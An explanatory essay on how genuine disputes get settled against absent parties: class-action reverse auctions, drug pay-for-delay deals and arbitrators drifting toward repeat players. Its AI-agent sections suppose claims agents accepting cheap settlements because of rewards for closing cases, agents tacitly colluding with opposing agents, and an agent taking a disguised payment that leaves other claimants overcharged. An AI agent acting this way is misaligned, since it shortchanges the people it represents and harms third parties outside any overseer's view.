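In a class action, one or a few people sue for everyone with a similar claim, and their lawyers conduct the case for the whole group. This makes it practical to sue over losses too small to justify separate lawsuits. It also lets a lawyer give up the claims of thousands of people who may not know the case exists, because a settlement usually binds everyone who doesn't opt out. The dispute is usually genuine, unlike a sham dispute, but the lawyer and the defendant may settle it on terms that suit them both and pay the class too little.

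The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, has said that lawyers for a class have an incentive "to sell out the class". A company being sued cares about the total it pays, and little about how the class and the lawyers divide it. It can save money by offering the lawyers a good fee and the class much less than its claims are worth.

### The reverse auction

The conflict is worse if several lawyers have sued over the same conduct. *Corruption of the Class Action* (Coffee, 1995) describes how the defendant can then hold a reverse auction, settling with whichever lawyer will accept the least for the class. Once a court approves that settlement, the rival cases end too, and the other lawyers may get nothing.

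Suppose a company sold faulty lamps to a million people, who lost $20 each. A strong law firm has an even chance of winning the full $20 million at trial, so $10 million would be a reasonable settlement. A weaker firm has filed the same claim but can't afford a trial. The company offers it a good fee to settle for much less.

| | Company pays | Lawyers get | Buyers get | Average per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
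| Settlement with the strong firm, at a 25% fee | $10 million | $2.5 million | $7.5 million | $7.50 |
| Settlement with the weak firm | $2 million | $0.9 million | $1.1 million | $1.10 |

The weak firm accepts because it would otherwise earn nothing. The company saves $8 million, $6.4 million of it at the buyers' expense. If the strong firm expects this, it may offer to settle for just as little, since $900,000 is better than losing the case to a rival. All of this can happen without anyone paying a bribe or discussing cheating the class.

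Coffee's main example of a mass-injury case was *Georgine v. Amchem Products*. Twenty asbestos producers negotiated with two law firms for months, then the two sides filed the complaint, the answer and the settlement on the same day. Most members of a national committee of plaintiffs' lawyers had already rejected a settlement with the same companies. The class covered future claims, so many of its members were not yet ill and had little reason to study a legal notice, which Coffee calls "rational apathy". The class's lawyers were also in a weak position because the courts would probably not have allowed such a class to go to trial. Coffee had testified, unpaid, for people who objected to the settlement. The US Supreme Court rejected the class in 1997.

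A judge can cut an excessive fee, but Coffee also describes a reward that doesn't appear in the fee. A company could settle a law firm's existing cases at the going rate if the firm agreed to accept less for future claimants in a class action. A judge who looked only at the firm's fee for the class action would miss this exchange, because the reward would come from the existing cases.

In a later case, H&R Block and Beneficial National Bank had made high-interest loans to 17 million customers who were expecting tax refunds. Quimbee's *Reynolds v. Beneficial National Bank* recounts that a rival class action in Texas was heading for trial with claims of about $2 billion. The companies settled with other lawyers for $25 million, or about $1.50 per customer. The Seventh Circuit overturned the trial judge's approval of the settlement in 2002 because the judge had not examined it carefully enough.

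Rival lawyers don't always get a chance to object. Justia's *Turrieta v. Lyft, Inc* describes three drivers who sued Lyft separately under a California law that lets workers bring claims on the state's behalf. Lyft settled with one, and the other two alleged a reverse auction. Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Holds That PAGA Plaintiffs Do Not Have A Right* (2024) reports that the court ruled 5–2 that those two had no right to intervene. Daily Journal's *High court win for employers, early PAGA claimants* reports a dissenting judge's warning that defendants could auction settlements "to the lowest bidder". The rule excludes the people who know most about what the claims are worth. But those people have a reason to allege collusion whether or not it happened, since they lose their own cases. ADR Services (2025) describes *Amaro*, another California case, where the court took the concern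 about a reverse auction seriously but found no collusion.

### How much reaches the class

Many settlements pay only people who file a claim. *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission, used data on 149 consumer settlements from seven companies that administer them. Where people had to file, the median claims rate was 9%, and the average weighted by the number of people notified was 4%. The sample mostly contains each company's largest settlements, so rates in smaller ones may differ.

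A claims process can make a poor settlement look generous. The lamp company could promise $20 to every buyer who files a claim and advertise the settlement as worth $20 million. If 4% of buyers filed, it would pay them $800,000. The weak firm's $900,000 fee would then be 4.5% of the advertised value but more than the buyers received.

The FTC's refund programme suggests that indifference to small sums isn't the only reason for low claims rates. When the FTC mails cheques to known customers, 67% of recipients cash them, but when people have to apply, usually only 5% to 20% do. The application form may not explain the whole gap, because the two kinds of case also differ in other ways. For example, the FTC requires applications when it lacks good customer records. Public Citizen's *Federal Trade Commission issues staff report on class action notices* (2019) concludes that settlements should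 pay people without a claim form whenever possible.

Jones Day (2020), a law firm that defends companies, studied 110 federal consumer-fraud settlements approved between 2010 and 2018. In those that required claims, class members received an average of 23% of the settlement amount. The rest went to lawyers, expenses and charities. Class members appear to do better in securities cases. *Approved Claims Rates in Securities Class Actions* (Yavorsky, Gemayel and Nguyen) found that approved claims covered about 44% of estimated damages in the median case. That figure measures dollars instead of people, so it isn't directly comparable, but investors with large losses have more reason to file.

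Other evidence suggests that lawyers' interests usually align with the class's. In court opinions on settlements from 1993 to 2008, Eisenberg and Miller found that the size of the class's recovery was by far the most important influence on the lawyers' fee. A lawyer paid this way has a reason to seek more for the class. This pattern doesn't rule out cheap settlements, though, because a lawyer can earn a normal share of a recovery that is far too small.

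### Warning signs in the Bluetooth case

The Ninth Circuit's *In re Bluetooth Headset Products Liability Litigation* (2011) concerned buyers who said manufacturers had failed to warn them about hearing loss. The class had bought more than 100 million headsets. The settlement gave buyers no money. It provided $100,000 for charities, new safety information, and up to $800,000 in lawyers' fees. The fees came to 83% of what the companies would pay, or 37% if the cost of notifying buyers is included. The court's usual benchmark is 25%.

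The appeals court listed three signs that lawyers may have traded away the class's money:

- The lawyers receive a disproportionate share, or are well paid while the class gets no money.
- The defendant agrees not to oppose the fee, an arrangement called "clear sailing".
- Any part of the fee that the judge refuses goes back to the defendant instead of to the class.

All three were present. The third also weakens the judge's incentive to intervene. The trial judge had seen no need to calculate the fee precisely, partly because a reduction would not have helped the class. The parties said they had used a neutral mediator and discussed fees only after agreeing on the main terms. The appeals court considered the mediator a good sign but not enough, and wanted evidence of when fees were discussed. It sent the settlement back for closer review without finding that anyone had colluded.

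A bad ratio can have an innocent explanation. The trial judge thought the buyers' case was weak, and a weak claim may deserve a small settlement even if lawyers spent years on it. *Did Bluetooth Headsets Further Damage the Class Action Settlement Process* (Bloomberg Law Reports, 2011) argued that the new scrutiny could block good settlements along with bad ones. The warning signs are therefore most useful for choosing which settlements to examine.

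### Judges, objectors and state officials

American law has three main checks on class settlements, the first of which is review by a judge. Under Rule 23(e) of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2018), a judge can approve a settlement only after holding a hearing and finding that it is "fair, reasonable, and adequate". The judge must consider whether the lawyers represented the class properly and negotiated at arm's length, whether the relief is adequate given the risks of trial and the lawyers' proposed fee, and whether the deal treats class members fairly relative to one another. The parties must also disclose any side agreements. The committee that drafted the rule suggests delaying some or all of the lawyers' fee until the court knows how many people have filed claims.

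By the time of a settlement hearing, both sides want approval, so the judge doesn't hear the opposing arguments that usually test a case. *Judges! Stop Deferring to Class-Action Lawyers* describes a judge who approved a settlement partly because he had "complete confidence in the ability and integrity" of lawyers he knew well.

*Settlement Scrutiny in the Wake of 2018 Amendments to Rule 23(e)* (Lewis, Johnstone et al., 2026) reports that appeals courts have become stricter about class-action settlements. In 2025, the Second Circuit held that under the current rule it could no longer presume that a settlement negotiated at arm's length was fair. The same year, the Ninth Circuit reversed an $800,000 fee award in a data-breach case where 1.8% of the class had claimed about $950,000. In a 2024 case against GoDaddy, the Eleventh Circuit threw out both the settlement and the fee, which the trial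 judge had based on the most that the class could have received, although only 24,059 of about 1.24 million class members had filed claims. These rulings don't show how many poor settlements trial judges approve without an appeal.

Objectors are the second check. Appeals depend largely on them because the settling parties have no reason to challenge their own deal. Seven class members brought the Bluetooth appeal. Their lawyer, Theodore Frank, later objected as a class member to a settlement over the merger of the brokers Schwab and TD Ameritrade. He argued in *Objection of Theodore H. Frank* (2025) that the settlement gave the lawyers $9 million and the class none of the relief it had sued for. Objections are rare. In the FTC's sample, 0.0003% of the people notified objected (about three in every million) and 0.01% opted out.

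Some objectors only want to be bought off. An objector's appeal can delay everyone's money, including the class lawyers' fees, so it can be worth paying the objector to drop it. The payment rewards obstruction if the objection was worthless. If the objection was good, the objector has sold an improvement that would have helped the whole class, which is much the same betrayal the objection was supposed to expose.

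Since December 2018, a judge has had to approve any payment to an objector for dropping an appeal against a class-action settlement. *Objector Blackmail Update* (Fitzpatrick, 2020) found six requests for approval in the first sixteen months, of which judges granted four. One of the approved payments rewarded objectors who had suggested a sweepstakes to encourage more claims. Two others were justified by the delay that dropping the appeal would avoid, although the objector had caused that delay. Fitzpatrick, who had lobbied for a complete ban, also compared the number of appeals in settled class actions before and after the change. Appeals rose from 107 in 2018 to 120 in 2019, while the number of settlements fell slightly. The count includes appeals by people other than objectors, so it is only rough evidence that the rule failed to deter objectors. The approved payments whose amounts were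 public did seem to reflect the hours worked, which would make it less profitable to object in order to be paid to stop.

The third check is notice to government officials. Under the Class Action Fairness Act of 2005, set out in the U.S. Code's *Judiciary and Judicial Procedure*, defendants have ten days after filing a settlement to notify a federal official and one in each state where a class member lives. The court must then wait at least 90 days before giving final approval. The officials have resources that an individual class member lacks, but the Act doesn't require them to do anything. In *Gibson v. NAR* (2026), the court found that no government body had objected within the 90 days. The officials may have thought the settlements were fair, or nobody may have examined them closely. No study seems to have counted how often officials object.

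### AI agents with many small claims

A company that sells AI claims agents could be in a position similar to a class lawyer's, because its agents might settle thousands of small refund claims for people who never read the terms. No study has tested whether agents would settle such claims for too little, so the comparison is an inference from the lawyers' incentives.

Suppose each lamp buyer has an agent, and the agent's vendor keeps 25% of whatever it recovers. A claim with an even chance of winning $20 is worth $10 on average, which would earn the vendor $2.50. If contesting the claim costs the vendor $2, it makes 50 cents on average, so it does better by accepting any offer above $2. A buyer whose agent accepted $3 would keep $2.25 instead of an average of $7.50.

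Automation could reduce this conflict. If contesting a claim cost 20 cents, the vendor would hold out for at least $9.20. But cheap litigation wouldn't help if the vendor earned a flat fee for each closed case, because it would gain nothing from a better result. The agent's reward could also be something other than money.

| Stand-in for the lawyer's fee | How it could encourage cheap settlements | What could reveal the problem |
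|---|---|---|
| The vendor's revenue | The vendor earns a flat fee per closed case, or the defendant pays it for other services. | The vendor's contracts, compared with what its customers recover |
| A reputation score | Opposing agents give better ratings to agents that settle quickly and cheaply. | Highly rated agents recovering less on similar claims |
| A training signal | The developer rewards closed cases without measuring how much the agent recovered. | The reward rule, and lower recoveries after training |

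Of these, a training signal would be the hardest to detect from a settlement, because it involves no payment and the terms wouldn't mention it. At first, the result might be poor bargaining rather than collusion. It would come closer to collusion if defendants' agents learned to offer quick, cheap settlements and the claims agents learned to accept them, even if the two never discussed it.

Coffee described an arrangement in which a law firm's existing clients do well at the expense of future claimants. A vendor with paying and free customers could also make a similar trade, obtaining full refunds for the paying customers in return for settling the free customers' claims for small sums. Each settlement might look reasonable by itself.

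A true reverse auction would be harder to arrange with AI agents. A class lawyer can bind people who never hired a lawyer, but an agent normally binds only its own principal, so one vendor's cheap settlement wouldn't end the claims of another vendor's customers. A reverse auction could still occur if an online marketplace chose a single claims agent for all its shoppers. If sellers provided most of the marketplace's income, vendors might compete for the job by promising to cost sellers less. Precedent could have a similar effect under Stone's draft, since a company could fight its first case against the least capable agent and cite the ruling against the rest.

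Agents that settle claims separately would also avoid the checks on class settlements. Rule 23(e) doesn't apply to an ordinary settlement between two parties, so a million $2 settlements could receive less scrutiny than one class settlement for $2 million. Cheap agents might make up for some of the lost scrutiny by reviewing settlements that their principals would never read. But they would also make it cheap to object to every settlement and wait to be paid to withdraw the objection.

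## How do pay-for-delay settlements turn a real dispute against buyers?

In a pay-for-delay settlement, a company with a patent on a drug pays a challenger to stay out of the market for a time. The patent dispute is genuine, and the companies may have fought it in court for years before settling. Unlike a class lawyer who fails her clients by settling for too little, the lawyers on both sides may serve theirs very well. Both companies end up with more than they could have expected from a trial, while patients and insurers keep paying the higher price.

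### Why American law invites the quarrel

A generic drug has the same active ingredient as a brand-name drug and usually costs much less. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 encourages generic makers to attack weak patents. The US Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Actavis, Inc* (2013) describes how this works:

1. The brand company lists its patents with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines.
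2. A generic maker applies to sell a copy, relying on the brand's own safety tests. It certifies that the patent is invalid or that its copy doesn't infringe it.
3. The law treats this application as an infringement, so the brand can sue before the generic maker has sold a single pill. If it sues within 45 days, the FDA usually has to withhold approval for 30 months.
4. The first generic maker to file such a challenge gets 180 days in which no other generic maker's copy can compete with it.

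Those 180 days can be worth several hundred million dollars. In 2006, the generic makers' trade association said that most of a generic's potential profit comes from that period.

Because the lawsuit comes early, settlement money also moves in an unusual direction. In most patent cases, the accused company has already sold the product and may owe damages, so it pays the patent holder to settle. A generic maker that hasn't sold anything owes no damages, so any payment goes from the patent holder to the company it sued. Lawyers call this a reverse payment.

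### A patent with even odds

Suppose a patent has ten years left and an even chance of surviving a lawsuit. The brand earns $100 million a year as a monopolist. With a generic on the market, it earns $40 million a year and the generic maker earns $20 million. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the lawsuit costs nothing, the court rules at once, and a dollar in ten years is worth as much as a dollar now.

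| Outcome | Brand earns | Generic maker earns | Years of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patent stands | $1,000 million | $0 | 0 |
| The patent falls | $400 million | $200 million | 10 |
| Average result of the lawsuit | $700 million | $100 million | 5 |
| Settlement: entry after five years, no payment | $700 million | $100 million | 5 |
| Settlement: no entry, $200 million payment | $800 million | $200 million | 0 |

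The settlement without a payment gives everyone, including buyers, what they could expect from the lawsuit. With the payment, each company gains $100 million at the expense of buyers, who lose five expected years of competition. Together the companies earn $100 million a year under the monopoly but only $60 million when they compete, so each year of competition they prevent gives them another $40 million to share.

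Any payment between $100 million and $300 million would leave both companies better off. The upper end is more than the $200 million the generic maker would earn by winning. The Supreme Court noted signs that real brands have sometimes paid a generic maker more than it would have earned by winning.

Even odds are plausible. A study cited in the dissent in *Actavis* counted 82 wins and 89 losses for generic makers over a decade, though the cases companies settle may differ from those they take to judgment.

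A large payment might suggest to other generic makers that the patent is weak and lead them to challenge it, but the Court thought the Act reduces this risk. Later challengers can't win the 180-day exclusive period, and they may face their own 30-month wait. The dissenting judges replied that several companies often file on the first day and share the exclusive period. In 2005, there were an average of 11 first-day applications per drug.

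The evidence partly supports both views. The FTC's *Overview of Agreements Filed in FY 2012* (2013) found that since 2004 brands had potentially paid more than one generic maker for 26 products, and as many as ten for a single product. But for 44 products, at least one later challenger settled without payment after an earlier one had apparently been paid.

### What the Supreme Court decided

The *Actavis* case concerned AndroGel, a testosterone gel sold by Solvay. In 2003, Actavis and Paddock applied to sell generic versions. Another company, Par, shared Paddock's legal costs in return for part of its profits. Solvay sued, and in 2006 they all settled. Actavis agreed to keep its version off the market until August 2015, 65 months before Solvay's patent expired, and to promote AndroGel to urologists. The other generic companies made similar promises. Solvay agreed to pay $12 million to Paddock,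 $60 million to Par, and an estimated $19–30 million a year for nine years to Actavis. The companies said the money paid for services. The FTC alleged that the services had little value and that Solvay was really paying its rivals not to compete.

A lower court had dismissed the FTC's case because the AndroGel settlement kept generics out for no longer than the patent could have. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to three. A valid patent lets its owner exclude competitors, but the parties had ended the lawsuit that would have tested whether this one was valid. The Court ruled only that the FTC should have the chance to prove the settlement was illegal.

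The FTC had also asked the Court to presume that such settlements are unlawful. The Court refused and told judges to use the "rule of reason", under which they weigh a deal's harm to competition against its justifications. They should consider how large the payment is, how it compares with the legal costs the brand would save, whether it buys services at a fair price, and whether anything else explains it. If none of these explains a large payment, the companies probably made the deal to keep prices high and share the profit.

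Judges usually don't have to decide whether the patent was valid, because the size of an unexplained payment is "a workable surrogate for a patent's weakness". In the example, losing the lawsuit would cost the brand $600 million, so if it had a 5% chance of losing, it would pay at most $30 million to avoid the risk. A payment of $200 million makes sense only if the brand thinks its chance of losing is at least one in three.

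Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the dissenters, objected that a company might be 95% sure of its patent and still pay a great deal to settle because it is averse to risk or litigation. For a company like that, a large payment does not show serious doubt about the patent. The majority answered that even a small risk of invalidity is a risk of competition, and that paying to remove that risk is the harm the law is meant to prevent.

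The deeper disagreement is over whether losing only a chance of competition counts as a loss to buyers. Roberts argues that a patent is either valid or invalid, whatever the parties believe, and that a company that stays within a valid patent takes nothing that belonged to buyers. In the example, buyers lose nothing if the patent was valid and ten years of competition if it was invalid, and because of the settlement nobody finds out which. That uncertainty seems less important across many cases. If a hundred brands with such patents all made this deal, buyers would lose about 500 years of competition in total, so the majority was right to count the chance as a loss.

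### What the settlements on file show

Congress has required drug companies to file these settlements with the FTC and the Justice Department since 2003. Without that requirement, the settlements would be private contracts that the companies had no reason to publicise.

In 2010, FTC staff estimated that pay-for-delay deals would cost American consumers $3.5 billion a year. They found that settlements with a payment kept generics off the market almost 17 months longer, on average, than settlements without one. The estimate reflects deals from the 2000s and can't be applied today, because companies have largely stopped making deals in that form.

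The FTC's latest settlement counts, in *Overview of Agreements Filed in FY 2021*, are already old. The FTC published its reports for 2018 to 2021 together in January 2025, according to the law firm WSGR's *Navigating Pharmaceutical Patent Settlements and Reverse Payments* (2025).

| Fiscal year | Settlements filed | Restrict entry and pay the generic maker | The same, leaving out those that pay only legal fees under $7 million |
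|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 2006 | 28 | 14 | 13 |
| 2010 | 113 | 31 | 17 |
| 2012 | 140 | 40 | 33 |
| 2013 | 145 | 29 | 15 |
| 2014 | 160 | 21 | 11 |
| 2016 | 232 | 30 | 1 |
| 2018 | 245 | 38 | 2 |
| 2021 | 199 | 33 | 0 |

The last column is more useful because a payment of a few million dollars may reflect only the cost of the lawsuit. In 2021, the payments averaged about $3.1 million. The FTC's $1.2 billion settlement with the generic maker Teva over the drug Provigil also uses the $7 million line. Pink Sheet's *Teva's Pay-For-Delay Settlement Restricts Brand-Generic Deals* reports that Teva accepted it as a cap on payments for saved legal costs.

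*Actavis* probably caused much of the decline, but not all of it. The Court ruled in June 2013, more than eight months into the fiscal year, and an appeals court had already called such deals presumptively unlawful in 2012. The FTC also categorises settlements without deciding whether they broke the law, so a settlement with "explicit compensation" may be harmless, and others may contain an unrecognised payment.

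### How the payment changed form

Even before 2013, brand-name drug makers compensated generic makers in other ways besides cash. FDAnews' *FTC Reports Slight Decrease in Pay-for-Delay Deals in FY 2013* reports that, of that year's 29 suspect settlements, 14 included cash described as legal fees and another 11 included a side business deal. For example, the brand-name maker might hire the generic maker to promote a drug, as Solvay did. The question is then whether it would have paid anyone else the same price.

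A brand can also compensate a challenger by promising not to sell an "authorised generic", which is the brand's own drug sold without the brand name. The brand is otherwise allowed to sell one even during the first challenger's 180 days. With that promise, the challenger has the generic market to itself and can charge more. Nearly half of the suspect settlements in 2012 contained such a promise. FTC staff recount that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, later upheld an FTC decision against a settlement that combined such a promise with other payments.

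Takeda made no explicit promise to hold back its own generic when it settled with Par over the bowel drug Amitiza in 2014, and it expressly kept the right to sell one. *$885M IBS Drug Verdict Tests Pay-For-Delay Limits*, an article by the law firm Katten, reports that Par agreed to wait until January 2021 before selling a generic and then to pay Takeda half of its gross profit. The royalty would fall to 15% if one more generic entered the market and to zero if two did.

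Invented figures show why Takeda might not want to use that right. Suppose Par would earn $100 million a year as the only generic seller and pay Takeda half. If Takeda entered too, competition might reduce the total to $80 million, or $40 million each. Par would pay Takeda 15% of its share, leaving Takeda with $46 million and Par with $34 million. Takeda would make $4 million less by competing and Par would make $16 million less, so neither needs a written promise that Takeda will stay out.

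A settlement can also limit how much the generic maker sells. A generic maker that may sell only a small number of packs gains nothing by cutting its price to win more customers, so it can charge almost as much as the brand. The effect is much like that of a cartel limiting output. FTC staff found such limits in 23 settlements, covering eight drugs, between 2018 and 2021. They also warn that a generous limit may leave competition almost intact, so each limit has to be judged against its market.

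In 2013, the FTC began to track ambiguous terms like these as "possible compensation" because, according to its *MMA Reports* (2020), staff could no longer tell what a complicated agreement would do from the document alone. In 2021, 17 settlements contained at least one such term, compared with 33 paid settlements in 2012, so companies don't appear to have replaced every open payment with a hidden one. But the count includes only the terms that FTC staff know to look for.

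### What buyers have to prove

The litigation over Revlimid, a cancer drug made by Celgene, tests whether a limit on how much a generic maker can sell may count as a payment. Celgene settled patent litigation with Natco, a generic maker, in 2015. The settlement allowed Natco to sell limited volumes from March 2022 and unlimited volumes from 31 January 2026, while the patents ran until April 2027, according to Fortune's *Celgene settles U.S. patent litigation for Revlimid* (2015). Hospitals and insurers later sued Celgene and several generic makers, alleging that the settlements let the companies split the market, so that the generic makers could also charge especially high prices.

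The judge let these claims proceed on 29 September 2026, in the US District Court for the District of New Jersey's *In re Revlimid & Thalomid Purchaser Antitrust Litigation* (2026). At this stage, a judge has to treat the complaint as true and decide only whether it describes a violation, so the buyers still have to prove that the limits worked as a payment. Sanofi's *Defendants' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2024), a filing in another drug case, records that the same court dismissed the buyers' earlier complaint at the same stage in June 2024.

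Amitiza's buyers had to prove their case at a four-week trial. On 18 May 2026, a federal jury in Massachusetts found that the royalty terms were a large and unjustified payment and that Takeda had implicitly agreed not to sell its own generic. It also found that without the deal a generic would have arrived in April 2018, 33 months earlier than it did. The jury put the overcharge at $885 million. Federal law triples most of that, so Takeda could owe about $2.5 billion. The buyers were the first private plaintiffs to win such a case before a jury since *Actavis*. Takeda has said it will appeal, and Vickers (2026) reports in *Takeda, Amitiza buyers to litigate damages calculation after US antitrust trial* that the two sides are still disputing the amount.

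To have antitrust standing in these cases, private buyers must show that the settlement itself raised the prices they paid, a burden the FTC usually doesn't face. Buyers of the cholesterol drug Lipitor failed to show this in the Third Circuit's *In re: Lipitor Antitrust Litigation* (13 August 2026).

Pfizer, which made Lipitor, settled several disputes with the generic maker Ranbaxy at the same time. Ranbaxy could sell its copy from 30 November 2011 if the FDA had approved it. Ranbaxy also paid Pfizer $1 million to end a lawsuit over a different drug. The buyers alleged that Pfizer's claim in that lawsuit was worth far more than $1 million, and that Pfizer was really paying Ranbaxy by dropping it for so little.

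The court ruled for Ranbaxy without deciding whether the deal was illegal. The FDA had found false statements in Ranbaxy's applications and serious problems at one of its factories in India. The agency approved the copy on the day the settlement allowed it to go on sale. The buyers argued that the FDA had been working towards that date and would have finished sooner if the companies had chosen an earlier one. The judges accepted that the FDA would have tried to meet an earlier date, but said the buyers hadn't shown that it would have succeeded. Evidence that it "may" have approved the drug even one day sooner was not enough. The ruling isn't binding in later cases, and it protected only Ranbaxy because Pfizer had already settled with the buyers.

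That test is hard to meet because the companies' agreement affected what evidence exists. Once they had chosen a date, the FDA had no reason to show how quickly it could have worked towards a different one. A settlement can therefore harm buyers and leave none of them able to prove it.

### California and the European Union

California has come closer to the presumption that the Supreme Court rejected. Its law, in force since 2020, presumes that a settlement harms competition if the generic maker receives anything of value and agrees to hold back its product. A promise not to sell an authorised generic counts as value, but permission to enter before the patent expires does not. The companies can defend the deal by showing that the payment was a fair price for other goods or services, or that the deal's benefits to competition outweigh its harm. But in 2022, a federal judge barred the state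 from enforcing the law against settlements made outside California.

European law is stricter than US law in some respects. In 2013, the European Commission fined the Danish company Lundbeck €93.8 million for paying generic makers to hold back copies of its antidepressant citalopram. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2021. If a generic maker has a real chance of entering the market, and the only convincing explanation for a payment is that the companies preferred not to compete, the agreement is illegal by its nature. The Commission doesn't have to prove that prices would otherwise have fallen, which is roughly what the Lipitor buyers failed to prove.

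The Court of Justice took a similar approach in its 2024 judgments on Servier's blood-pressure drug perindopril. Krka, a rival, received a licence to sell in several central and eastern European countries and stayed out of Servier's main markets further west. The court agreed with the Commission that this divided the market, although licences are very common in honest patent settlements.

### Do these settlements bring generics sooner?

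Companies defend the settlements by saying that they save the cost of a lawsuit and let generics enter the market before the patent expires, and both claims can be true. The *Actavis* dissent cites an estimate that a typical lawsuit of this kind costs about $10 million. Takeda points out, in a statement carried by ChemXplore's *Takeda*, that Par could enter the market more than six years before the Amitiza patent expired and 17 months before the FDA approved Par's own version.

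Saved legal costs can justify a payment of roughly the same size, but not one of $200 million. A generic that enters before the patent expires may still enter later than buyers could expect from a trial. Suppose the brand in the example pays $100 million and the generic enters after eight years. The brand earns $780 million and the generic maker $140 million, so both do better than in court. The companies can truthfully say that the generic will arrive two years before the patent expires, but with even odds at trial, buyers could have expected five years of competition instead of two.

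Roberts made a better argument, which is that companies settle more easily when they have more to trade. Suppose the brand thinks its patent has a 60% chance of surviving and the generic maker thinks 50%. Without a payment, the brand won't accept entry in less than six years and the generic maker won't wait more than five, so they can't agree. A payment of $30 million with entry after six and a half years would be just acceptable to both. The payment makes the settlement possible, as Roberts suggested, but the generic arrives later than either company's estimate implies.

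Roberts also predicted that the ruling would discourage settlements. The FTC's figures give little support to this, since companies filed 140 settlements in 2012 and 245 in 2018, though the total also depends on how many lawsuits companies start, so it can't show what would have happened without *Actavis*. The figures do show that companies can settle many patent disputes without large payments. Of the 199 settlements filed in 2021, 152 restricted the generic's entry with no payment that the FTC could identify, and 167 allowed entry before the patent expired.

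### The same bargain between AI agents

An AI agent could strike such a bargain without deceiving anyone. Suppose a mill charges each of 500 bakeries a $200 surcharge every year under an ambiguous clause in its standard contract. One bakery's agent files a claim to get its $200 back. Because the ruling would count as a precedent under Stone's draft protocol, losing could eventually cost the mill $100,000 a year. The mill's agent offers the bakery $5,000 to withdraw. If the bakery's agent has been instructed only to recover as much as possible, it should accept, and the other 499 bakeries will keep paying the surcharge.

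The dispute in this case is real, the arbitrator is honest, and both principals would be pleased with their agents. A check for linked parties or forged evidence would find nothing. No experiment has tested whether AI agents would make this deal, though simulated firms have divided a market without being told to.

The bakeries have a protection that drug buyers often lack, because the first bakery to file has no special advantage and any of the others could bring the same claim. Paying all 500 bakeries $5,000 each would cost the mill $2.5 million, so it would want to keep the payment secret or disguise it, perhaps as a discount on next year's flour. Two agents that negotiate many contracts with each other could easily spread the payment across those contracts, as Pfizer and Ranbaxy allegedly did across two lawsuits.

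The test in *Actavis* would still be useful, because $5,000 is far too much for a claim worth $200 and the arbitrator's fee doesn't account for the difference. But someone has to see both numbers to compare them. Drug companies must file their settlements with the FTC, while a private deal between two agents might leave no record except a withdrawn claim.

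## How do arbitrators come to favour the parties who choose them?

Capture works through the people who judge, unlike a pay-for-delay settlement, which companies can reach without a judge's help. It often benefits repeat players, parties that appear before the same judges or service many times, usually against one-time opponents. If arbitrators earn money only when the parties choose them, and one side knows their records better than the other, the wish for more work can be enough to make them favour that side without a bribe.

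### Striking names from a list

Americans who open a brokerage account almost always agree to take any dispute to arbitration instead of court. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers, runs these cases and keeps a roster of more than 7,000 arbitrators. Under its standard procedure, a computer draws ten names at random for each seat on the panel. The customer and the brokerage firm can each strike up to four names, and both rank the rest. The arbitrator with the best combined ranking gets the seat and typically earns between $1,200 and $2,900, while the others on the list earn nothing.

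*Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) examines 4,699 of these disputes from 1998 to 2019 to find out who benefits from the strikes. The median customer asked for $240,000, and awards averaged 53% of the amount claimed.

The researchers first estimated how generous each arbitrator was compared with others who heard similar cases in the same place and period. The details of a case explained 19% of the variation in awards, and adding the arbitrator's identity raised this to 55%. About half of that increase is a statistical artefact, because shuffling the arbitrators' identities across cases still raised the figure from 19% to 37%. The remaining differences are still large. An arbitrator who is less generous than about five in six colleagues awards 14 percentage points less than average, or $33,600 on the median claim.

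For 536 cases, the data also included the full lists of names. Arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50% more likely to get the case than those who gave above-average ones. If both sides were equally good at striking names, they would remove the most extreme arbitrators on each side, and leaning towards the industry would not help an arbitrator get work.

The gap probably exists because firms know more about the arbitrators. Brokerage firms reportedly keep private lists of arbitrators to strike, while most customers go through arbitration only once. Customers with a lawyer who specialised in these cases got arbitrators whose usual awards were about 8 points higher than those of the arbitrators who heard the cases of customers without a lawyer.

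### How honest arbitrators drift

These comparisons show which arbitrators firms prefer, but not whether the roster as a whole favours firms. If every arbitrator came to favour firms equally, the differences between them would disappear. Egan and colleagues therefore built a model of how arbitrators respond to the prospect of being struck from the list.

In the model, each arbitrator has an honest view of the fair award and can choose to depart from it. The firm strikes the four most generous names out of ten. The customer, who doesn't know the arbitrators' records, strikes four at random, and chance decides among the names that are left. The model's formulas give these chances of selection for an arbitrator who has already made it onto the list:

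| The arbitrator is more generous than | Only the firm knows the records | Both sides know the records |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the roster | 16.6% | 4.1% |
| 50% of the roster | 12.4% | 24.6% |
| 80% of the roster | 1.4% | 4.1% |

If the choice were random, each arbitrator would have a 10% chance of being chosen. When both sides know the arbitrators' records, their strikes favour arbitrators with moderate records. When only the firm knows the records, an arbitrator who is generous to the other side is hardly ever chosen.

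The right-hand column assumes that the two sides want different things. If they secretly wanted the same ruling, as the bakers did, they could use their eight strikes to remove everyone except the two arbitrators most likely to give it to them.

An arbitrator's expected reward for appearing on a list is:

*chance of selection* × (*fee* − *θ* × *distance from the fair award*)

*θ* measures how much the arbitrator dislikes making an award that seems unfair. The researchers set the fee at $1,200 and estimated *θ* at $10,000, so each percentage point away from the fair award feels to the arbitrator like losing $100.

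Suppose an arbitrator is more generous than 80% of the roster. If she rules as she thinks fair, she can expect 1.4% of $1,200, or about $17, each time her name comes up. Suppose also that cutting her awards by five points would bring her to the middle of the roster. Her discomfort at doing so would offset $500 of the $1,200, but her expected reward would rise to 12.4% of $700, or about $87. Other generous arbitrators face the same choice. As they cut their awards, the middle of the roster moves down, giving those already there a reason to cut theirs too, even though nobody has paid a bribe or asked for a favour.

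Arbitrators' concern for fairness limits their drift towards the industry. The model predicts that if they cared only about money, they would all become as friendly to the industry as possible, whatever they privately believed, and would therefore all rule alike. Some earlier researchers treated such uniformity as a sign of a healthy system, because it can also arise when two well-informed sides each strike out anyone who favours the other.

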